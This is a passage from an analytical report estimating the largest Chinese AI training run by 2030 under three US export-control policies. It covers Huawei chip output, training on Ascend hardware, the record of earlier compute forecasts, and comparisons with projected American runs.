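Developers spend most of their remaining compute on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Epoch AI measured this for MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) by comparing each company's research computing bill with the estimated cost of the final runs for the models it released. The bills, which the companies disclosed before their share sales, cover October 2024 to September 2025 for MiniMax and July 2024 to June 2025 for Zhipu. The model releases cover a period of the same length starting three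 months later, because companies pay for a model's training some months before they release it.

Epoch AI priced the final runs at rental rates, assuming 15% to 35% utilisation for the main training, and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The resulting shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Zhipu.

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6% to 24%. The 12.2% figure is a lower bound because Epoch AI could not also remove the cost of Hailuo's experiments from the total.

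These are shares of a year's spending, but a final run occupies its chips for only part of the year. If a company spends evenly through the year and does all its final training in one 90-day run, a 12.3% share means the run uses half of the company's research chips while it lasts. At MiniMax's 22.6%, it uses over 90%. Both companies released several models, so their largest runs used smaller fractions than these. A quarter to four-fifths of a company's research chips is a reasonable range for one large run.

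A company that follows others might be able to spend less on experiments and more on the training run itself. Epoch AI found that MiniMax fits this pattern but Zhipu doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally.

### Training on Chinese chips

Many of the chips China adds by 2030 will be Huawei's, so the size of the largest run also depends on whether developers can train on them. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, reportedly R2. The model's main run is also said to have failed on Huawei's Ascend chips, though this is less well documented than the delay.

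The evidence since then is much stronger for the later stages of training than for pretraining. After DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, Reuters reported that some of the training had run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei did not specify which stage, and Tech Buzz China concludes that there is no evidence V4's pretraining ran on Huawei hardware.

In June a Huawei-led team claimed to have post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines a finished model, and 1,000 of these chips are equivalent to only about 770 H100s. Chinese chipmakers still struggle with the rest of training, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026).

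Zhipu says it used domestic chips for the whole of GLM-Image's training. But GLM-Image has only 16 billion parameters, probably 10 to 100 times fewer than Zhipu's largest models, according to *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026). The paper examines job postings from six Chinese developers for evidence of the hardware they use. ByteDance, for example, advertised for one engineer to speed up inference with Nvidia's software and another with experience of Ascend and Cambricon chips. The paper's guess that developers rarely pretrain large models on domestic chips is tentative, because job postings show which chips a company uses but not how many.

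The main exception is Meituan's LongCat-2.0. From Meituan's figures of 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion tokens, Tech Buzz China estimates that training took about 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the central estimate for the largest Chinese run. Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800, which rules out the 910C and points to something like the older 910B. Fifty thousand 910Bs would take about 33 days to complete the run. Meituan says it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model, but nobody outside the company has verified this. LongCat performs below the leading models, so it shows that a large domestic run is possible, but not that one can produce a frontier model.

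Chinese chips also take longer to do the same work. Tech Buzz China calculates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about 49 days to pretrain a model of Kimi K3's size, with a range of 33 to 146 days. The 49-day figure implies that the cluster achieves about 23% of its peak 16-bit performance, including time lost to failures and restarts. At 23% of peak instead of 35%, a Huawei cluster would complete a run about a third smaller in the same time.

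DeepSeek plans to try again with its V5 model, which it intends to train on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, Li (2026) expects the 950 to be V5's main training hardware. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek工程師參與華為晶片設計 訓練環節徹底「去輝達化」* (2026) reports that pretraining on 950DTs could begin at the end of 2026, though tests were still under way. Huawei engineers have been working in DeepSeek's offices, and DeepSeek has published software that adapts its calculations to Ascend chips.

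That software is real progress, but Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026) cautions that DeepSeek measured some of its results on a hand-tuned experimental setup, and that tests of components don't show how a full training run would perform. V5 will be the best test of that so far. If DeepSeek pretrains it on tens of thousands of 950DTs without long delays, other developers will have much less reason to save their Nvidia chips for pretraining.

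A developer can't easily combine all its chips in one training run, because Nvidia, Huawei and the smaller Chinese brands use different software, networks and number formats. Tech Buzz China found little public evidence of anyone training one model across several brands. Developers can still use the smaller brands' chips for experiments and inference, leaving a large uniform cluster free for the main run.

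### Ambition and scarcity

The leaders of Chinese developers usually say they keep their runs small out of necessity. Lin said that American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts and put huge amounts of it into next-generation research. In the minutes, Liang attributes all the differences in talent, models and applications to computing resources. He sees no ceiling to the gains from scaling language models, and wants to cut DeepSeek's lag behind the leading American companies from 12–18 months to 3–6 months.

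Liang also described the kind of run he would like to do. He said the largest models have about 800 billion active parameters, compared with tens of billions in the best Chinese ones. Pretraining such a model on 35 trillion tokens would take 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*, he thought a very large model would need around 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s. The 950s would cost about $8 billion at the price per H100e that Huawei paid at Horinger. That is slightly more than the $7.4 billion DeepSeek had just raised, which fits his remark that the company couldn't afford a model of that size even if it spent all the new money on computing.

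The 160,000 950DTs that DeepSeek now plans to install would take it 80% of the way there. This plan is better evidence of its intentions than what Liang said, because he was asking investors for money at the time and had reason to sound ambitious.

Public money is also going to Chinese AI developers. The state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund invested in DeepSeek, whose managers put research ahead of short-term revenue, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). WireScreen (2026) traced 18.1% of Moonshot AI's Chinese company to government bodies. But investing in a developer doesn't necessarily let the state direct it. Liang supplied 20 billion yuan of DeepSeek's first funding round himself, and the South China Morning Post expects this to keep him in control. He told investors that the government wouldn't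 give him "a single cent".

### Following at lower cost

Others in China doubt that the country needs enormous runs. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, predicted in November 2025 that the world would have too much computing power, according to Caixin Global (2025). He had a reason to play down the shortage, since Huawei can't make enough chips to end it. But official policy also emphasises use over size. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) describes a decades-long plan to make computing power as easy to use as electricity. Such a grid would share computing power among many users, whereas a very large run would reserve a cluster for one model.

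Developers also need less computing power to follow the leaders than to lead. Liang said that DeepSeek had matched American companies' results with about a twentieth of their computing power, though this is a large claim from an unconfirmed document. Developers can train on the answers of stronger models, as Anthropic says MiniMax did with over 13 million exchanges with Claude. They can also improve a model without repeating pretraining. DeepSeek says that an updated V4 Flash, with the same size and design as the April preview, beat the much larger V4 Pro preview on several agent and coding tests after more post-training alone.

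Chinese developers may also lack some of what would make a giant run worthwhile. Liang said half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, and time limited this work more than money or chips did. Yao Shunyu of Tencent thinks Chinese researchers are expert at getting the most from a few chips but lack the "risk-taking spirit" to define the next paradigm. Because developers give away many of their models and compete on price, a company that spent billions on a run could struggle to earn the money back.

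Both sides are probably describing the same behaviour. Developers save compute because they have little of it, and the savings make a small run good enough for a while. DeepSeek's purchase plans suggest that it would use more chips for training if it had them. But given the arguments for following, a company is unlikely to stop serving customers or give up most of its experiments to match the largest American run. The largest Chinese run should therefore grow with chip supply but stay well below what the national stock would allow.

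### A run pooled by the state

Beijing could order companies to combine their chips, as the concentration argument assumes, and it has created some of the means to do so. Party and government guidelines in October 2026 called for an integrated national computing network, and Liu Yunjie, a leading network scientist, cites tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart was 98% as efficient as at a single site, according to Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*. Without the size of the models or the number of chips, the result is weak evidence about frontier training.

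The large domestic clusters announced so far look like shared services. Sugon 8000, which can hold over 100,000 Chinese accelerators, will serve universities, companies and individuals through the national network. Its first showcase projects included meteorology and materials research (Global Times' *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (2026)). JD Cloud and the chipmaker Moore Threads plan a 100,000-chip cluster that will also be open to other companies (Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026)).

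Huawei has designed larger clusters. Verdict lists one with more than 500,000 Ascend chips and a later one with more than a million. The later cluster would use Ascend 960s and provide about 1 million H100e, enough to perform 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation. It would need about as many chips as Huawei can make with Chinese memory in all of 2028.

Preparations for a pooled run would probably be visible. Huawei would have to send most of its output to one site while ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent waited. Engineers from rival companies would move to a common project, and someone would need to test training on far more than 50,000 Ascend chips. A site with 500,000 H100e built like Horinger would draw about a gigawatt. 聯合新聞網 reports that Huawei will allocate most of the first Ascend 960DTs to DeepSeek, which may be a faint early sign of pooling. But Huawei could have commercial reasons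 for favouring DeepSeek, which is fixing Huawei's software.

A pooled run by 2030 has perhaps a 5% chance. Beijing would have to believe that one model mattered more than the products and services it wants AI to improve, and companies would resist handing over chips that earn money. A pooled run could also use at most about a quarter of national compute, because Chinese-made chips were 32% of the total in ChinaTalk's count and came from more than a dozen incompatible product lines.

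### The share of national compute in one run

Without pooling, the share follows from three estimates. The table applies them to a company of ByteDance's size, the most likely to do the largest run, and counts chips abroad as part of the national total:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's share of all compute available to Chinese developers | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| Part of the company's compute left after serving users | 20% | 40% | 60% |
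| Part of the remainder that the final run takes for 90 days | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| National compute in the run | 0.8% | 5% | 19% |

The three inputs are unlikely to be all low or all high at once, so a defensible range is 1% to 15%, with 5% as the central figure. The central figure is much higher than the 0.7% used by the largest run so far, but it is close to the 5.5% of American compute that the central American run would use in 2030. It is also close to Liang's request for 50,000 GB300s, which would have been 4.5% of the national total at the end of 2025. If the outside estimate of its size is right, the ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Southeast Asia equals 22% of that total, so a company could reach 15% by devoting most of its best cluster to one model.

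The share would probably be higher under tight controls than under loose ones. With fewer chips in the country, a developer that wanted to stay within a year or two of the American leaders would have to use a larger fraction of them for each run, and weaker companies would be more likely to drop out. With plentiful chips, more developers could compete, and much of the extra computing power would go to serving customers.

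## How earlier forecasts of Chinese computing power have fared

Any estimate for 2030 needs a forecast of how many AI chips China will have, and such forecasts have often been wrong by a factor of two or more within a year. Forecasters have mostly underestimated Huawei's output and overestimated legal imports. Nearly all the figures for what actually happened are also estimates, because outsiders have to infer Huawei's production from parts, plans and leaks. The main exception is Nvidia's reported sales.

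Analysts' expectations of the October 2022 controls are hard to score. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, calls the controls weak in hindsight because China still obtained a substantial number of chips through legal loopholes and smuggling. It tentatively estimates that the controls made computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. CNAS's low forecast of smuggling in 2023 may have been right, as nobody has measured how many chips were smuggled that year, but smuggling soon grew far beyond the forecast.

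### Huawei's output

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He also warned that China was catching up quickly. Three months later Patel and colleagues called the 200,000 figure far off and said they expected 805,000 Ascends in 2025, up from 507,000 in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated 800,000 for 2025. Both estimates are about four times Kessler's upper limit, but they are not fully independent because Epoch AI uses some of the same SemiAnalysis data.

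Kessler may have counted only what Chinese factories could make. Huawei also had 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC. If a 910C takes two dies, a 910B takes one, and 80% of chips survive packaging, that stock could have supplied nearly every Ascend chip made in 2024 and 2025.

Press reports were also low. Blablová and Rahman cited reports of 200,000 chips in 2024 and a target of 400,000 for 2025, and noted that actual output might be lower. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, about twice as many as in 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year*. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, but the same month Patel and colleagues estimated 2025 output at 653,000, more than twice as many.

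McGuire's high case, which he meant as a generous test, came closest. It put Huawei's output at 800,000 chips in 2025 and two million in 2026.

Patel and colleagues were much too low for 2026. They forecast that Ascend output would fall to between 250,000 and 300,000 chips as foreign memory ran out, against Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million. In computing power, the gap is between at most 230,000 H100e and 880,000. The difference of 650,000 H100e has four parts:

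- Ascend 950PRs, which probably use no HBM, add 380,000.
- 910Cs with foreign memory left over from earlier years add 340,000.
- Memory smuggled in 2026 adds 40,000. Patel and colleagues had assumed no smuggling.
- Chips with Chinese HBM provide 110,000 less than the top of the forecast.

Patel and colleagues had dismissed chips with slower memory, but Huawei built them. The forecast was too low by a factor of about two, instead of four, if we count only chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which are best suited to training.

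Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million is partly a forecast, because the year hasn't ended. Half of it comes from a press report that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of its 950PR chips. If Huawei shipped only half of those, the total would be about 1.1 million, still nearly four times what Patel and colleagues expected.

The Institute for Progress used similar forecasts of 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei in 2026. Feith (2026) repeated them in Senate testimony that June, expressing them as 1% to 2% of American output. Epoch AI's estimate equals about 230,000 B300-equivalents, or 3.4% of American output. Counting only the chips with HBM, it falls to about 130,000, which is within the Institute's range.

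In September 2025 Huawei said its 950PR chip would ship in early 2026 with Huawei-designed high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* (2025). The chip arrived on time, but probably without true HBM.

### National totals

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, did much better on China's total stock. In April 2025 he projected that the world would have 18 million H100e at the end of the year and Chinese users about 13% of them, or 2.3 million. The world total was roughly 20 million, and ChinaTalk's count gives China 2.8 million, or 14%. ChinaTalk's range, 1.8 to 4.8 million, is wide enough to fit many forecasts, but Dean's reasoning was also sound. He assumed that enforcement was weak and that Chinese users had about half of the chips outside the United States and China, many of them in Malaysia and Singapore.

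Dean's later forecasts look less accurate. He expected the whole world to make 25 million H100e in 2026, but Epoch AI thinks Nvidia alone will ship 23 million, so China's share is probably falling. He also projected 100 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2027, which would give China about 13 million. To reach that, China would have to add about 10 million in two years, but Huawei will make 880,000 in 2026 and perhaps 400,000 with Chinese HBM in 2027.

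Dean also expected China to move most of its computing power into a single national AI effort by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project expected the effort to start in 2026 and eventually use about 10% of the world's AI chips. There is no sign of such an effort yet. An error about pooling would matter more for forecasts of the largest training run than an error about China's total computing power, because a pooled project could use far more chips than any one company has.

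The choice of unit can also make a forecast look right or wrong. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's work, considers an 11% Chinese share plausible for 2026 because Epoch AI's ownership data gives 11.5% in gigawatts. In H100e, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. Chinese chips use more power for the same work, so measuring by power makes China's share look larger.

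The research firm IDC projected that China would have 1,037 exaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025 and 2,782 by 2028, according to Tao. The official figure for the end of 2025 was 1,590, about 50% higher than IDC's, and a later official total of 1,882 is already two-thirds of the 2028 projection. But the official figure was only 788 exaflops in June 2025, and doubling it in six months would have taken about 800,000 H100e, nearly as many as all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count. The increase probably came from counting more kinds of computers as well as from new chips, so it's unclear how far off IDC was.

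### Legal imports in 2026

After Trump approved H200 sales, Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling study, forecast that China would acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% to come from legal H200s, about 25% from Huawei's domestic production, and the rest from smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad through proxies.

His central figure for legal imports was therefore about 190,000 B300-equivalents, or 730,000 H200s. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold at most 90,000 H200s (about 24,000 B300-equivalents) in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping. That is at most about an eighth of what he expected. The reported 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would have brought the total close to his figure if Beijing had let them in.

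Grunewald's range for H200s ran from zero to 300,000 B300-equivalents, so he had allowed for almost none arriving. He forecast about 80,000 from Huawei, while Epoch AI's equivalent figure is 230,000. If smugglers brought in between half and all of the 480,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates for 2025, China's total for 2026 would be about 320,000 to 380,000 B300-equivalents. His forecast of the total may still prove very accurate because the large errors in its two main parts, too high for H200s and too low for Huawei, mostly cancel out.

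### A market on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP

Forecasts of the size of Chinese training runs are much rarer. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a question titled *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^26 FLOP in China*, with a deadline of the end of 2026. Traders put the chance at 71% at one point in 2026, but there were only 13 of them. To count, a run must take place in China and be supported by a credible report with a valid calculation.

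One trader, apparently a bot, had bet against it when the price was 86%, though the trader still put the chance at 68%. The trader argued that the largest known domestic run, for DeepSeek's V3, was 33 times too small, that the biggest developers were moving their training abroad, and that a report with enough detail might never appear.

No documented Chinese run had reached 10²⁶ FLOP by early December, so the question will probably resolve to no. A run of that size needs only about 37,000 H100e for 90 days at 35% utilisation, or 1.3% of ChinaTalk's total for China. The traders could therefore have been right about China's chip supply, but they probably gave too little weight to how developers divide their chips and how little they disclose. An undisclosed run could also have passed the threshold, in which case their only error would be expecting it to be disclosed.

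### The record so far

| Forecast | Date | Outcome | Main cause of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS: hundreds to low thousands of chips smuggled in 2023 | 2023 | 2023 unknown; about 140,000 in 2024 | Smuggling grew very fast |
| Dean: China has 2.3 million H100e at end of 2025 | April 2025 | 2.8 million (range 1.8–4.8 million) | Small error |
| Dean: one national AI effort by end of 2027 | April 2025 | No sign so far | Beijing's choices |
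| Kessler: at most 200,000 Ascends in 2025 | June 2025 | About 800,000 | Probably dies from TSMC |
| Patel and colleagues: 250,000–300,000 Ascends in 2026 | September 2025 | About 1.5 million | Chips without HBM; leftover foreign memory |
| Institute for Progress: 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents from Huawei in 2026 | Late 2025 | About 230,000 | Chips without HBM |
| IDC: 1,037 exaflops at end of 2025 | 2025 | 1,590, official count | Probably a change in counting |
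| Grunewald: about 190,000 B300-equivalents of legal H200s in 2026 | After H200 approval | At most 24,000 in the quarter to 25 October | Beijing withheld import approval |
| Grunewald: 320,000 B300-equivalents in total in 2026 | After H200 approval | Perhaps 320,000–380,000 | Two errors cancelled out |
| Manifold: 71% chance of a 10²⁶ FLOP run in China | 2026 | None documented by early December | Developers' choices and secrecy |

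### Errors about technology and about policy

Forecasters have judged the difficulty of Chinese chipmaking fairly well. CXMT's HBM, for example, has been late, and Blablová and Rahman's prediction that China would stay at least one hardware generation behind has held so far. The clearest technical underestimate was of ordinary memory production. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to reach 490,000 wafer starts a month in 2030, but by June 2026 SemiAnalysis expected about 500,000 by 2028.

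The larger errors arose because Huawei found ways around the bottleneck. It used dies and memory from abroad, then designed a chip for the memory it could get. A forecast that multiplies the supply of one scarce part by a yield leaves out such responses, so it will tend to be too low.

Past underestimates don't mean that forecasts for 2030 should be raised by the same proportion, because much of the unexpected output came from stocks of foreign parts that will soon be gone. Repeating that output would require a new stockpile. China could keep making chips with slower memory, but they would increase training capacity by less than they increase the chip count.

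Forecasters' errors about policy have gone in both directions and are harder to correct. Washington repeatedly changed its rules on chip sales and remote access between April 2025 and November 2026, and Beijing kept out most of the chips that Washington had approved. Forecasts that count on Chinese use of foreign data centres, including Dean's, may fail next. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* in The Indian Express.

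### How wide the ranges for 2030 should be

Forecasts for a single source of chips need very wide ranges. Forecasts of Huawei's output and of legal imports have been off by factors of two to eight within about a year, and legal imports can fall to nearly zero. National totals have been easier to forecast, because errors partly cancel out and the stock of chips China already has changes little. Grunewald's range for the total, from about half his central figure to twice it, seems about right for one year ahead, though a single forecast is weak evidence.

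Ranges should widen as forecasts look further ahead. If a one-year forecast is uncertain by a factor of two, the total for mid-2030 would be uncertain by a factor of about 3.7 either way if each year's errors were independent, or 11 if forecasters made the same mistake every year. The smaller factor is more reasonable when policy is held fixed, because the largest repeated errors would probably come from policy.

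The largest run also depends on how much of the national total one developer uses, which could be 1% to 15%, with a central estimate of 5%. If that share varies independently of the total, the two uncertainties together give a range under any one policy from about an eighth of the central estimate for the largest run to five or six times it. The central estimate differs between policies, so a single range for all three would also need a probability for each.

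## The largest Chinese training run by 2030 under three export policies

If American policy stays as it was in early December 2026, the largest Chinese training run completed by the end of 2030 will probably use about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about 65 times the central estimate for the largest Chinese run so far, and a thirtieth of the central estimate for the largest American run by 2030. Tighter controls would roughly halve the Chinese figure, and looser ones would slightly more than double it. These estimates are this report's own, because published forecasts mostly stop at national totals. The calculation adds up the chips from each source, multiplies by the share one run would use, and converts the result into FLOP.

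### Which chips count

The calculation counts only chips that exist by the middle of 2030, because later ones would arrive too late for a 90-day run that finishes that year. This leaves out about 60% of 2030 chip output.

The estimates also exclude old chips. According to IFP, earlier generations were used to train frontier models for roughly four years. On that basis, chips that arrived in China before mid-2026 won't contribute to the largest run of 2030. They total about 2.6 million H100e, made up of the 1.8 million in mainland China at the end of 2025 and about 0.8 million that Chinese factories and smugglers added in the next six months. Many will still work in 2030, and developers can use them to serve customers, so leaving them out makes the estimates slightly too low.

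### The unchanged case, step by step

If policy doesn't change, Chinese factories will supply most of the chips. Huawei should make about 400,000 H100e with Chinese memory in 2027 and 1 million in 2028. The estimate for 2030 is much less certain. Epoch AI thinks that CXMT could reasonably make ten times as much high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. That would take half as many wafers as Epoch's optimistic case and support 6 to 9 million H100e. If CXMT only keeps adding ordinary capacity at its present pace, its memory would support 4 to 6 million. Both ranges assume that Huawei's 2030 chip, the Ascend 980, gets three times as much computing power from each gigabyte of memory as the Ascend 960, though Huawei has published no specifications for the 980. The central estimate of 5 million allows for a shortfall.

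Other Chinese chip designers probably add half as much again as Huawei. The Institute for Progress used that proportion for 2026, and it is roughly consistent with the amount of Chinese memory that would be left after Huawei took its expected share.

| Period | Huawei (million H100e) | All Chinese brands (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2026 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2027 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2028 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
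| 2029 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| January to June 2030 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 6.0 | 9 |

The 2029 figure assumes that output grows at a constant rate between 2028 and 2030. It fits McGuire's estimate for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that Chinese factories won't make 3 million H100e in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

The other three sources add much less. Smugglers bring in about 0.2 million H100e in the second half of 2026 and 1.8 million between January 2027 and June 2030. Legal imports add 0.1 million, all of it H200s that reached China before Nvidia stopped shipping them. Chinese developers also use 1 million H100e abroad in mid-2030. The total is 12.1 million.

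The size of the run follows in five steps:

1. One run uses 5% of the total, the central estimate for a developer of ByteDance's size. That is 605,000 H100e.
2. At 989 trillion operations a second each in 16-bit arithmetic, these chips have a peak speed of 6.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.
3. At 35% utilisation, they deliver 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.
4. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, that comes to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.
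5. In 8-bit arithmetic the chips work twice as fast, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

A cluster of 1 million H100e would perform 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic under the same assumptions, or 5.4 × 10²⁷ in 8-bit. The estimates below use 8-bit arithmetic because the largest American runs of 2030 will probably use it, and because Huawei's Ascend 950 and later chips support it.

By this estimate, the largest Chinese developer would have about 3 million H100e in mid-2030, a quarter of the national total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI already had 1.7 million at the end of 2025, after quadrupling its computing power in each of the two previous years. The Chinese run would need about 1.3 gigawatts if its chips used as much power per H100e as those at Horinger, so electricity is unlikely to limit it.

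### Chips available under each policy

The same method gives totals for the other two cases. The low and high figures are the ends of the range for each source.

| Source (million H100e, mid-2030) | Tightened: low, central, high | Unchanged: low, central, high | Loosened: low, central, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 3, 4.5, 8 | 4, 9, 15 | 4, 9, 15 |
| Legal imports | 0, 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.7 | 3, 6, 14 |
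| Smuggled chips | 0.3, 0.7, 1.6 | 0.8, 2, 5.5 | 0.5, 1.3, 3.7 |
| Chips abroad | 0.05, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.3, 1, 3 | 4, 12, 23 |
| Total | 3.4, 5.5, 10.5 | 5, 12, 24 | 12, 28, 56 |

In the tightened case, the United States and its allies cut off chipmaking tools and servicing in mid-2027. In the central estimate, CXMT still reaches the 55,000 memory wafers a month expected at the end of 2027, using tools it already has, and then stops expanding. Chinese brands together would then make about 1.4 million H100e a year. In the low estimate, CXMT stays at its end-2026 level of 30,000 wafers a month. In the high estimate, it stockpiles enough tools before the ban to keep expanding as it would have without one, and the shrinking supply of logic dies limits production in 2030.

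For the unchanged case, the low figure for Chinese-made chips assumes the growth in memory output comes a year late. The high figure starts from Epoch AI's optimistic memory forecast. In the first half of 2030, that much memory would support 7 to 10 million H100e across all Chinese brands, but the factories could make logic dies for only about 6 million. The high total is therefore 15 million instead of 16 to 19 million.

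The loosened case uses the same figures for Chinese-made chips, because it changes the rules on selling and renting chips but not on chipmaking tools, and Huawei can already sell every chip it makes. Legal imports range from 3 million H100e, if China buys 880,000 H200s a year, to 14 million, if it buys 2.5 million H200s a year until the end of 2028 and then 2.5 million B300s a year.

Imports could be much larger if the United States removed its limits. If China bought 26% of Nvidia's output, as in the Institute for Progress's conservative B30A scenario, it would get about 26 million H100e in 2028 alone. At Epoch AI's price of about $40,000 for a B300, or $16,000 per H100e, those chips would cost over $400 billion, more than twice what Rhodium expects Chinese companies to invest in AI infrastructure in 2027. Even without controls, Chinese buyers probably could not afford nearly that many chips,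 though falling prices would help.

Chips abroad are the least certain source, even for the present. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026), published before the November rule, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e for the amount that Chinese companies rent. The upper figure is a bound, not an estimate. But if Chinese companies were renting several million H100e in 2026, the central figure for the unchanged case depends on the new rule removing most of that access. A weakly enforced rule would then leave more than 1 million H100e.

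### Results beside the American figures

Each central estimate in the next table assumes that one run uses 5% of the central estimate of the national chip total. The ranges extend from about an eighth of the central figure to about five and a half times it. They combine uncertainty in the national total, judged from earlier forecasts, with uncertainty in the share that one run uses.

If export controls are loosened, the formula gives a high estimate of 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but the cluster would cost about $140 billion, twice the most that ByteDance considered spending in total in 2026. This assumes a price of roughly $35 billion per 10²⁸ FLOP, between those projected for Huawei chips and for the best American chips in 2030. A more realistic upper end is 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, for about $105 billion.

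| | Low (FLOP) | Central (FLOP) | High (FLOP) | Central American run ÷ central Chinese run | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightened | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁷ | 70 | 4.4 |
| Unchanged | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.8 × 10²⁸ | 30 | 3.6 |
| Loosened | 1 × 10²⁷ | 7.6 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁸ | 13 | 2.7 |
| Largest American run | 2 × 10²⁸ | 1 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁹ | | |

The last column shows how long before the end of 2030 an American developer would have completed a run of the same size, if American runs grow by a factor of 2.6 a year from Grok 4 to the central figure. In the unchanged case, the American run would have finished around the middle of 2027.

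The ratios depend much more than the delays on how fast American runs grow. Under unchanged controls, the central estimate for the largest Chinese run would be 6 times smaller than the low American figure and 150 times smaller than the high one, with delays of 2.6 and 4.0 years respectively. Faster American growth lengthens the delay because American developers pass any given size sooner, and it also makes each year of delay correspond to a larger ratio.

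The ratios of 13 to 70 fall within the range of 10 to 100 that Lin Junyang gave for the current gap between American and Chinese laboratories, as reported in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. He was comparing companies' total computing power, not single training runs, so this is only a rough check.

A delay in run size need not cause an equal delay in what models can do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways in which a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute might keep up. Inventing better algorithms probably favours the developer with more compute, which can run more experiments. Copying published or leaked ideas helps both sides. Training on a stronger model's answers helps the developer with less compute the most, perhaps reducing the compute it needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is patchy. In one test,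 the reduction in pretraining compute was several-fold on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions but at least a hundredfold on a mathematics benchmark.

If these methods save a factor of three to five, a Chinese run of 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP could match a run of about 2 to 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP without them. That would put a Chinese developer roughly one to one and a half years behind the central American path in the loosened case, and still about three years behind in the tightened case. Anthropic expects an American lead of 12 to 24 months in 2028 if the United States tightens its controls. Three years is a good deal longer, but the two estimates don't conflict, because Anthropic's is for an earlier date and for models' abilities rather than training compute.

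### If the whole country trained one model

A single national run would be far larger. The ceiling below assumes that every chip available to Chinese developers is used to train one model for 90 days, at 35% utilisation and in 8-bit arithmetic.

| | Whole stock, central (FLOP) | Whole stock, high (FLOP) | A quarter of the central stock (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightened | 3.0 × 10²⁸ | 5.6 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁷ |
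| Unchanged | 6.5 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
| Loosened | 1.5 × 10²⁹ | 3.0 × 10²⁹ | 3.8 × 10²⁸ |

China's whole chip stock would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, only at the high end of the loosened case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) projects that the largest run in the world in 2030 will also use 10,000 times GPT-4's compute if training compute keeps growing at its present rate, and that such runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. A 90-day run of that size takes about 37 million H100e in 8-bit arithmetic, three times China's central stock in the unchanged case. Even in the central estimate, the largest American run would use 19 million H100e, more than China's entire central stock in the unchanged case.

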